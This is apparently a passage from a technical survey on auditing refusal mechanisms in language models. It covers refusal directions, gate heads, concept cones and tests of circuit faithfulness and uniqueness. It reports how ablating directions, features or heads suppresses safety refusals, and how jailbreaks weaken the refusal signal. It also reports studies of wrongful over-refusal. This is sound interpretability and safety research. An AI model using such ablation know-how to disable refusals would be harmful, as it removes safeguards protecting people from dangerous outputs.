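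Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Some evidence suggests that the direction also matters when nobody intervenes. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with versions rewritten by six jailbreak methods. All six usually reduced the alignment between the model's activations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with models normally using the direction.

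### How many components write along the direction

Many components may contribute to a single refusal direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the attention and MLP layers that write this direction to the residual stream. They removed the direction from each layer's output separately, before that output was added to the stream. They started with every layer below the point where the intervention works best, then repeatedly dropped from this set the layer that made the least difference.

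| Model | Layers left in the set | Share of components below that point | Effect, compared with removal from the stream itself | Success rate using only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

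The sets are not arbitrary, since a core of 8 to 12 components always remained when the researchers broke ties between layers at random. They conclude that refusal comes from a sparse, identifiable mechanism. "Sparse" is fair in contrast with a signal spread over every layer, but ten to thirteen whole layers is still a large mechanism. The five attention layers in the set for Gemma-2-2B contain 40 heads, compared with the three named in the illustrative claim at the start of this account, and each MLP layer has thousands of neurons.

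Siu and colleagues call these sets of layers "sufficient", meaning that intervening there is enough to suppress refusal. They did not test whether the layers could produce a refusal with the rest of the network ablated, and they don't claim that the sets are the smallest possible. In Qwen3-4B, the direction still had a noticeable effect in the excluded layers.

Attention layers provided most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, while the outputs of some MLP layers opposed the refusal direction. Zong and colleagues found that copying MLP weights restored more refusals than copying attention weights. These results may be compatible because the two studies measured different things. Safety training may mainly change how MLP layers respond to a distinction that attention layers already supplied.

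### Several directions with similar effects

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found directions by gradient descent instead of by taking a difference of averages. They trained each direction to meet three goals: adding it should cause refusal, removing it should stop refusal, and removing it should not change answers to harmless requests. Across seven models, removing the trained directions damaged TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average than removing the averaged direction. Some of the damage from the averaged direction was therefore avoidable, and came from other information that direction carried.

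They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another, except the zero vector. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions all affect refusal. If refusal depended on one direction only, a second direction at right angles to it should have no effect.

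Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose a request produces the values $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ along two such directions, and a later layer adds $a$ to $b$, giving $b = 2$. Removing $a$ before that layer leaves $b$ at 1, even though the intervention didn't change $b$ directly. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are representationally independent, meaning that removing either one doesn't affect the other in later layers. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test.

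If removing any one of several directions stops refusal, none of them is an effective backup for the others. A fourth example network, D, runs on the same code as A, B and C and has $v = (0.75, 0, 0.75)$. On the harmful input, $s = 0.75 + 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$, so D refuses. Removing either contributing neuron lowers $s$ to −0.25, and D complies. D therefore needs both of its contributing neurons, whereas C needs only one of its two. Ordinary chat models resemble D in this respect. Coalson and Hong call them "fail-open" because losing one feature is enough to disable refusal even though others remain.

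The cones are weaker evidence about how a model works without intervention. The dispute between Makelov and Wu and their colleagues showed that a direction trained for its effect can act through pathways that are normally inactive. The cones show that refusal can be controlled in many ways, but the model may not use all of them for an ordinary request.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) says the study found the two representations at different token positions. Frank adds that Zhao, Huang and colleagues intervened on both directions and used the representation of harmfulness as a safeguard. This safeguard can work only if a model still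 represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it.

Researchers can also study this question using harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) computed a direction for these mistakes in Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the direction for harmful requests. The cosine between the two was 0.41 at layer 17, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 would mean they were at right angles. If the direction for harmful requests encoded only the decision to refuse, the two should have been much closer.

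Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 65% to 20% and wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, so the two kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism. The sample is narrow, since all 48 wrongful refusals in the main data set came from translation and sentiment analysis. The direction also differed between tasks, so a wider range of tasks could give a different average.

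### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control knob

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled eleven sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too vague to answer, and questions that assume the model has a body. They computed a direction for each set from 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 that do not. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

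Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses nearly everything, so the tests at lower strengths matter more. In those tests, wrongful refusals also rose along with justified ones, although the directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near their starting value of 50%.

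The directions differed more clearly in the wording they produced. One led the model to stress that it is not human, another led it to express confusion briefly, and several led it to mention law or morality.

Removing the safety direction largely suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets had a much broader effect, reversing 69.5 to 87.1% of refusals in a pooled test set, depending on the model. On that pool, removing the safety direction alone reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with its strong effect on safety refusals unless the pool contained few of them.

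Joad and colleagues analysed the directions using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Features associated with refusal could reconstruct each set's direction with an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97. A small core of features recurred across the sets, and a larger number were specific to particular subjects or styles. A language model labelled the features, so their names are less certain than the overlap between sets.

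Network D shows how a single control can coexist with several internal features. Whether it refuses depends on one number, $s$. On the harmless input, adding 1.5 to neuron 1 raises $s$ from −1 to 0.125, and the network refuses. Adding 1.5 to neuron 3 has the same effect. Someone who records only refusals would see a single control, although two neurons affect it. If neuron 1 also raised the score of the word "illegal" and neuron 3 raised the score of "as an AI", a reader could tell from the refusal's wording which neuron the experimenter had changed.

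Khindkar and Povarova tested this difference in wording in Gemma-2-9B. They used ten prompts about the model itself that it already declines, such as requests for its system prompt. Adding the direction for harmful content raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the direction changed the kind of refusal. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

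They also removed 250 autoencoder features associated with one category at a time:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect. Each of the other removals mainly reduced refusals in its own category, which is good evidence that the mechanisms are partly separate, though each percentage is based on 10 to 20 prompts. The loss was also less serious than the 35% suggests. According to a language model that judged the responses, most of the lost refusals had become evasions, and the tested model disclosed little more than before.

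Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the best-controlled comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 groups of four similar prompts. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's details, and another asks for something it should not provide. The other two are close variants that it should answer. Subtracting each variant from its partner removes most of the influence of topic and format. In six models, the cosine between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

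Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This figure adds no information beyond the cosine $c$ between the two directions, because it equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Even two directions at right angles, which share nothing, would give 0.71.

In a separate test, classifiers trained on safety refusals correctly recognised 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases, but classifiers trained on knowledge refusals recognised only 58 to 63% of the safety cases. Near the end of the network, knowledge refusals moved towards words about uncertainty and safety refusals towards words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. However, the asymmetry between the classifiers was already present in early layers, so at least some information about the reason exists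 before the supposed second stage. The late divergence may also look sharper than it is, because activations usually grow from layer to layer and the measure does not correct for this.

These results affect how to interpret the direction that Cyberey and Evans proposed for the skipped reasoning in the smaller DeepSeek models. If moving activations along that direction suppresses or restores reasoning, the direction controls the behaviour. This would not show that the models have a dedicated part for skipping reasoning, or that censorship uses only this direction. Establishing both claims would require finding the components that write the direction and checking whether censorship can still occur by another route after the direction is removed.

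### A model trained to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong tried to make a model's refusal survive the removal of any one direction from its activations. They found a refusal direction, removed it, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then looked for a new direction and repeated the process ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. The training also kept answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

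In the resulting version of Llama-3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to only 1%. A comparison model, trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, also acquired several directions that affect refusal, but removing all ten raised its rate from 0% to 97%. The number of directions alone therefore does not show whether they can replace one another.

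Only the first five of the ten directions were consistently active on harmful requests, and the other five hardly appeared in the activations. When the researchers added the directions one at a time to harmless requests, three of the ten brought compliance below 10%. Calling all ten working backups would therefore be an overstatement. The model still refuses with all ten removed, so it must be using something the search did not find. Coalson and Hong suggest a non-linear mechanism.

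The experiment proves that a language model's refusal need not depend on one direction, or even on ten known ones. An auditor who removed ten genuine refusal directions from this model would see almost no change, as would one who removed a single neuron from network C. The experiment provides little evidence about how common such redundancy is in models with ordinary training.

### Auditing a claimed gate head

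Attention heads are closer than directions to what most people would call a component. Frank reports that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced safety behaviour to a small number of heads, and that Chu and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that detect harm from heads that produce refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues cite similar work in which removing "safety-critical" neurons made models less robust. Such a result may only mean that later layers need a constant signal from those neurons, as with Yavuz's capital-city neurons.

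Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026) makes a more specific claim and reports enough detail to audit it. It proposes that a "gate" head in the middle of the network reacts to sensitive content and triggers later "amplifier" heads, which push the output towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is head 17 in layer 17, which Frank labels L17.H17.

His search began with direct logit attribution, a calculation of how much a component's output adds directly to the score of one token compared with another:

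$$\text{DLA}_c = x_c \cdot (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}})$$

Here $x_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the residual stream, after the final rescaling. The $u$ vectors are the rows of the last matrix that produce the scores of a refusal token and an answer token. If $x_c$ adds 0.5 to the score of "Sorry" and subtracts 0.2 from the score of "The", the attribution is 0.7. Frank averaged the attribution over several refusal tokens and subtracted the value for a matched control prompt.

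Attribution needs only one ordinary run per prompt, but it misses any influence that passes through later components. A head whose only function is to activate other heads can have an attribution of zero. The proposed gate ranked 292nd by attribution among Qwen's 1,152 heads, so this method alone would not have found it.

Frank chose ten candidate heads by a further intervention and then swapped each head's activations between a sensitive prompt and its control. He measured how much less likely the control prompt's answer becomes when the model reads the sensitive prompt instead. Replacing L17.H17's activation in the sensitive run with its control activation closed 1.13% of this gap, which he calls the head's necessity. The reverse swap produced 0.34% of the gap, which he calls its sufficiency.

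To test whether these effects could be due to chance, he randomly reversed their signs 10,000 times. The real combined score was about 70 times the random average, and no random draw reached it. This is strong evidence that the effect is not zero, but it doesn't show that the head is important, because even a tiny effect can score far above the random average if it is consistent across prompts.

Removing the gate head weakened the contributions of five of six later heads to refusal and strengthened that of the sixth. As a control, Frank removed ten random heads from similar depths, using 20 pairs of prompts. Removing the gate weakened later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most influential of them. The gate had a larger effect than any of the random heads, but the average random head still produced more than a third of that effect.

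The measure for Qwen also does not isolate refusal. Its 120 sensitive prompts concern Chinese politics, and the model refused only nine of them. Most of the evidence is therefore about shifts from the control answer to evasion or propaganda, as well as to refusal.

Phi-4-mini is a better test because its prompts were harmful requests that it reliably refused. Swapping the activations of its proposed gate, a head in layer 13, also had larger effects (about 3.4% necessity and 3.3% sufficiency). Frank then removed heads and counted refusals, first with an automated method and later with human raters who did not know which heads were missing.

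| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated count | Refusals, human count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| A group in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | not reported | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | not reported | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

The gate is not necessary for refusal in Phi-4-mini, but it may sometimes be able to cause it. The model refused none of 120 harmful requests written in a cipher. After Frank inserted the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals. Nobody has checked those labels by hand, and a similar experiment in Qwen produced no refusals, even with ten heads.

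Removing ten heads across layers had by far the largest effect, leaving fewer refusals than removing the group of 26. Frank did not compare this with removing ten random heads from the same layers, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to these ten. In Gemma-2-2B, removing all the selected groups left 29 of 30 refusals, although its gate had passed the internal tests. Frank describes the gate as "a localized trigger within a distributed cascade" and says it is not a discrete head.

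Maskey and colleagues also found little effect from single heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced only one head's output at a time, at the last token, with its output from a prompt that the model answers. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 wrongful refusals. For harmful requests, none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of ten refusals, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 26%. These results fit either redundant heads or a signal spread over many heads.

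### Which of these mechanisms is discrete

None of the candidates has met all three conditions for a discrete mechanism.

| Candidate | Few components | Other abilities intact | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The averaged refusal direction | No. It is one direction, but ten to thirteen whole layers write most of it. | Mostly. Truthfulness scores fall slightly. | Partly. Most safety refusals stop, but system prompts and other kinds of refusal still work. |
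| The directions in a concept cone | Unknown. The study looked for directions, not for the parts that write them. | Mostly, and with less damage to truthfulness. | Yes for ordinary requests, since removing one direction is enough. |
| The shared core of refusal features | Unknown. Few features recur, but many components may write them. | Unclear. The core also serves refusals unrelated to safety. | No. Features for particular categories also contribute. |
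| The ten directions in Coalson and Hong's model | Unknown. | Unknown. The training preserved most abilities, which is a different question. | No. The model refuses without them. |
| The gate head in Phi-4-mini | Yes, one head. | Unknown. | No. Refusal hardly changes without it. |
| The ten heads in Phi-4-mini | Yes, 10 of 768 heads. | Unknown. | Mostly. Eight of 33 refusals remain. |

The ten heads in Phi-4-mini are the closest match to the part described in the opening claim. Two experiments that need little compute would test them further: removing several random groups of ten heads from the same layers, and measuring arithmetic, factual recall and reading without the ten selected heads. If removing random groups had little effect on refusal and the model kept its other abilities without the selected heads, Phi-4-mini would have a fairly compact refusal mechanism spread over several layers,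 even though no single head turns refusal on or off.

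## Whether an explanation is complete and the only one that fits

A list of heads, such as the ten in Phi-4-mini, is only part of an explanation of refusal. A complete explanation also describes how the heads connect and what each head computes. The components and connections together form a circuit. An auditor has to check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and whether it leaves anything out. The auditor also needs to know whether a different circuit would pass the same checks.

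### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the network's output still matches that of the intact network. They may count how many answers the circuit still gets right or measure how much of the logit difference it keeps. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known circuit, a set of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to name the indirect object of a sentence. This circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

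A third measure compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_{\text{full}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the full network opens with a refusal with probability 0.9 and the circuit does so with probability 0.6, it is about 0.23.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on what the tester ablates. A circuit consists of edges, and each edge links a component that writes to the residual stream to a component that reads what it wrote. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with keeping only the selected edges. For one set of edges in Pythia-1.4b, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Interpreting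 a high faithfulness score therefore requires knowing which edges stayed intact and what replaced the others.

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. Example network C refuses through neurons 1 and 3, either of which is enough. A circuit with only neuron 1 refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, just as C does. But if the tester removes neuron 1 from both, C still refuses and the circuit doesn't. Wang, Variengien and colleagues call a circuit $C$ complete if it keeps matching the full network $M$ after the same damage to both:

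$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

$F$ is the average score on the task, and $K$ is any set of components in the circuit. If $F$ is the value of $s$ on the harmful request, removing neuron 1 gives $F = 1$ in the full network but $F = -1$ in the one-neuron circuit, so that circuit fails the test. The circuit with neurons 1 and 3 passes. A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample and search for the worst cases.

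A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. If this means that removing any single component must change the answer, minimality conflicts with completeness, because neither neuron in C would qualify. Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping a component if removing it changes the answer after some others have been removed, as removing neuron 3 does once neuron 1 is gone.

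A search that removes components one at a time can also stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that combines its components by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components include $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$ and $v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the whole network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is faithful because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful alone. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is also faithful, and removing either or both of its components breaks it. So even a circuit from which nothing can be removed may be larger than another faithful circuit that shares no component with it.

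### Causal scrubbing

These tests examine which parts matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, also tests whether each part computes what it is claimed to compute. If an explanation is right, two inputs that are equivalent under it at some component should be interchangeable there. The tester therefore replaces the component's activation with its value on a random equivalent input, and does this throughout the explanation. For parts thought to play no role, the tester uses activations from any random input. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform as well as before.

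Take a network with two neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 if the request contains the word "bomb", and neuron 2 is 1 if it contains "bath". The network refuses if

$$s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

is above 0. The test set has four requests, for recipes for bread, bath salts, a bath bomb and a bomb. Only the bomb request gets a refusal, with $s = 0.5$.

Suppose two researchers explain this behaviour differently. On the harm account, neuron 1 detects harmful requests and neuron 2 has no effect. On the word account, neuron 1 detects "bomb", neuron 2 detects "bath", and the network refuses requests that contain the first word but not the second. Both accounts predict the right response to all four requests, so we cannot choose between them from behaviour alone.

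Scrubbing the harm account works as follows:

1. For the bomb request, the tester takes neuron 1's value from a random harmful request. There is only one, so the value stays at 1.
2. Neuron 2 supposedly doesn't matter, so its value comes from any of the four requests. It is 1 half of the time, which makes $s = -0.5$, and the network complies.
3. For a harmless request, neuron 1's value comes from one of the three harmless requests. It is 1 if the tester draws the bath bomb. Combined with a 0 for neuron 2, this causes a wrongful refusal one time in six.

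The scrubbed network responds correctly 75% of the time on average, the same as a network that never refused anything, so the harm account fails. Scrubbing under the word account only replaces each "bomb" or "bath" value with an equal one, so every response stays the same.

In a deeper network, the tester repeats the swaps at every layer because each replacement activation depends on earlier components. Scrubbing can detect that an explanation omits something, but not that it is too detailed. For example, the claim that neuron 1 records the exact wording of the request would pass, because no two requests would count as equivalent and nothing would be swapped. A good score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the explanation is also simple.

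### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction treats the explanation as an algorithm and compares it with the network under matching interventions. In the usual test, the tester picks a base input and a source input, then runs the algorithm on the base input with one variable set to the value it takes on the source input. The tester then does the same in the network with that variable's counterpart. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

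Suppose the base is the bath bomb request and the source is the bomb request. In the harm account's algorithm, the variable "harmful" changes from 0 to 1, so the algorithm refuses. In the network, neuron 1 is 1 on both requests, so copying its value from the source changes nothing and the network complies, contrary to the algorithm. In the word account's algorithm, the variable "contains bomb" is also 1 on both requests, so the algorithm complies, as the network does. When the tester swaps neuron 1 in all 16 pairs, the harm account agrees with the network on 12 pairs and the word account agrees on all 16.

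This standard is stricter than ordinary activation patching because the explanation has to predict the result of each intervention, including those that should change nothing.

### The objection from flexible mappings

A variable's counterpart need not be a single neuron. Researchers often train a mapping that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign the variable to some of those coordinates. They swap the values of those coordinates between runs and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Most studies allow only linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

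*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping between them is unrestricted, any algorithm and any network that both give the right outputs can be aligned perfectly. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output can be produced by some activation.

The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. A mapping can use one coordinate for "harmful" and another to record which of the four requests the network received. When the tester flips the "harmful" coordinate, the mapping has to convert the result back into some pair of neuron values, and it is free to choose a pair that gives the desired answer:

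| Request | Ordinary values of $(h_1, h_2)$ | Values after flipping "harmful" | $s$ after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.5 (refuses) |
| Bath salts | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 2.5 (refuses) |
| Bath bomb | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 3.5 (refuses) |
| Bomb | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | −3.5 |

With this mapping, the harm account matches the network on all 16 pairs, even though no neuron detects harm. The mapping creates this match by steering the network into states that no request produces.

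Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They used sentences with two names, as in the Mary and John example, and an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. A flexible mapping aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia-410m throughout training and even before it, when the weights were random. The model learned the task only after about 3,000 steps. The same method aligned the algorithm with smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. A perfect score with a flexible mapping is therefore not evidence that a network implements the algorithm.

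One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In Pythia-410m, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a measure of the mechanism should. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

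Another reply is to require that the mapping generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. As with probes, an ordinary split between training and test sentences would not have revealed this, because the mappings worked on new sentences that used names from the training set. An untrained network with the same architecture is also a natural control. If the mapping works equally well with random weights, its success does not depend on anything the model learned.

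The objection is weaker against claims about named components. A claim that three particular heads carry the harm signal requires no trained mapping. A single refusal direction is an intermediate case, because researchers choose it from many candidates, but that choice gives them far less freedom than training a non-linear mapping would.

### Thousands of explanations for tiny networks

Even with strict limits on the mapping, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR for two inputs and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons'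 activations. They also searched the network for places where each of two different XOR algorithms could be running. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

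These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. The 85 circuits also had to pass only a faithfulness test, which even the incomplete one-neuron circuit in network C would pass. Stricter tests would probably shorten the lists, but they might still leave more than one explanation, since the two rival algorithms for XOR both passed the interchange test.

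The researchers ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works. Uniqueness matters more to an auditor. If either of two circuits can produce a refusal, a report that names only one would lead readers to expect, wrongly, that refusals would stop if that circuit failed. The same problem arises in language models, where Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer.

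### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues studied non-uniqueness in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from earlier in the text, so that after "A B C D … A B C" they should continue with "D". Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth mixed all four. An automated method called ACDC then searched for a circuit by deleting every edge whose removal barely changed the output. Three text samples per condition for each model gave 75 circuits.

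In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for copying words from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, about 39%, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search. The low overlap is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Each circuit also worked on inputs from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits got 88% of cases right on their own band and 86% on the others. The researchers then isolated the edges common to all five conditions (the core) and measured how much a circuit's remaining edges added. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band, depending on the model. The researchers describe the added edges as specific to one band, but the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit,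 which suggests that the test added every edge outside the core, including those that several bands share. The result is still good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with the more common words got 72% right when tested on the rarer ones, compared with 92% in the other direction. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges.

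A further test copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with one band into a run with another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time at the best layer. That layer was usually close to the end of the network, where the copied vector already holds the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model computed the two bands' answers in different ways.

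The positive control is more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on the prompt's first token. They confirmed by direct ablation that the rules depended on different components in six of these networks. The procedure being tested then found circuits that did not transfer between rules, so it can detect a difference in mechanism when one exists.

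Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equally good circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. They recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy on the copying task by about five percentage points. However, both tasks are simple, and the models belong to one family. A mechanism that handles rare and common words the same way could still handle two kinds of harmful request differently.

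### 15,840 ways to analyse one model

Researchers also have to choose how to search for an explanation, and their choices may affect the conclusion. Mahale (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. If a provider includes a circuit in that documentation, a second analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible result.

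The study used GPT-2 small and sentences about indirect objects. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, ablation type, faithfulness measure and prompt sample, and took every option from published software. One search method crashed on all its runs, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves.

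Two of these claims drawn at random differ 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) placed the behaviour in many components, mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in a few components in late layers. The choice of faithfulness measure has more influence than any other single choice, but even if everyone used the same measure, two claims would still differ 59.4% of the time.

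Much of this disagreement reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale left size out of the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The two leading claims may also conflict less than they seem. The known circuit for this task uses heads in both early and late layers, so a search that keeps ten edges and one that keeps thousands could emphasise different layers of the same mechanism. Even so, an auditor who read only one report would look in the wrong layers for part of that mechanism.

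With size held fixed, claims that included size class disagreed in 27.5% of pairs for the circuits the searches found, compared with 42.3% for random circuits with the same number of edges. The searches therefore found something real about the model, but too unreliably for a single result to count as the explanation. Mahale proposes that a claim should be fit for filing only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses support it. That threshold is a matter of judgement, but reporting the share of analyses that support a claim would be useful whatever the threshold.

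The study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to refusal in a modern chatbot. More than half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four measures of faithfulness, because the size rule discarded far more circuits under the other three. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Why the two studies disagree about interchangeability

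Mahale considered whether the different circuits were equivalent versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues had found, and rejected the idea. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

The circuits in the two studies differed greatly in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In GPT-2 small, accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and a third of the circuits had ten edges. The task is a choice between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A circuit with 51% accuracy barely does better than that, and one would not expect it to be interchangeable with another circuit.

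The search methods partly explain this. Mahale used methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients and keep the highest-ranked edges, which may not connect into a working circuit. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, accuracy in the four larger models fell to between 2 and 15%. They had also varied only the input text, while Mahale varied the method itself.

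"Interchangeable" also has a different meaning in each study. In the Pythia study, circuits count as interchangeable if each can do the task on the other's inputs. A high kappa also requires them to fail on the same examples. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples in the larger models, but did not correct for chance. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. So the Pythia circuits might also have had a kappa near zero.

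Kappa stayed below 0.05 in GPT-2 small even for the largest and most accurate circuits, so poor circuit quality cannot fully explain the low agreement there. One possible reason is that the random seed determined which prompts the study sampled. If Mahale scored circuits from different seeds on different prompts, most pairs could not have agreed beyond chance. Scoring only the accurate circuits from both studies on one shared set of prompts would settle much of the disagreement.

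Neither study shows which circuit is closest to what the model does when nobody intervenes. To find out, researchers need networks whose circuit they know in advance.

### What a proof can add

The tests above all use a sample of inputs, so a circuit that matches the network on 1,000 requests may fail on the next one. A formal guarantee is much stronger because it covers every input in a stated region, but researchers have so far obtained such guarantees only for small networks.

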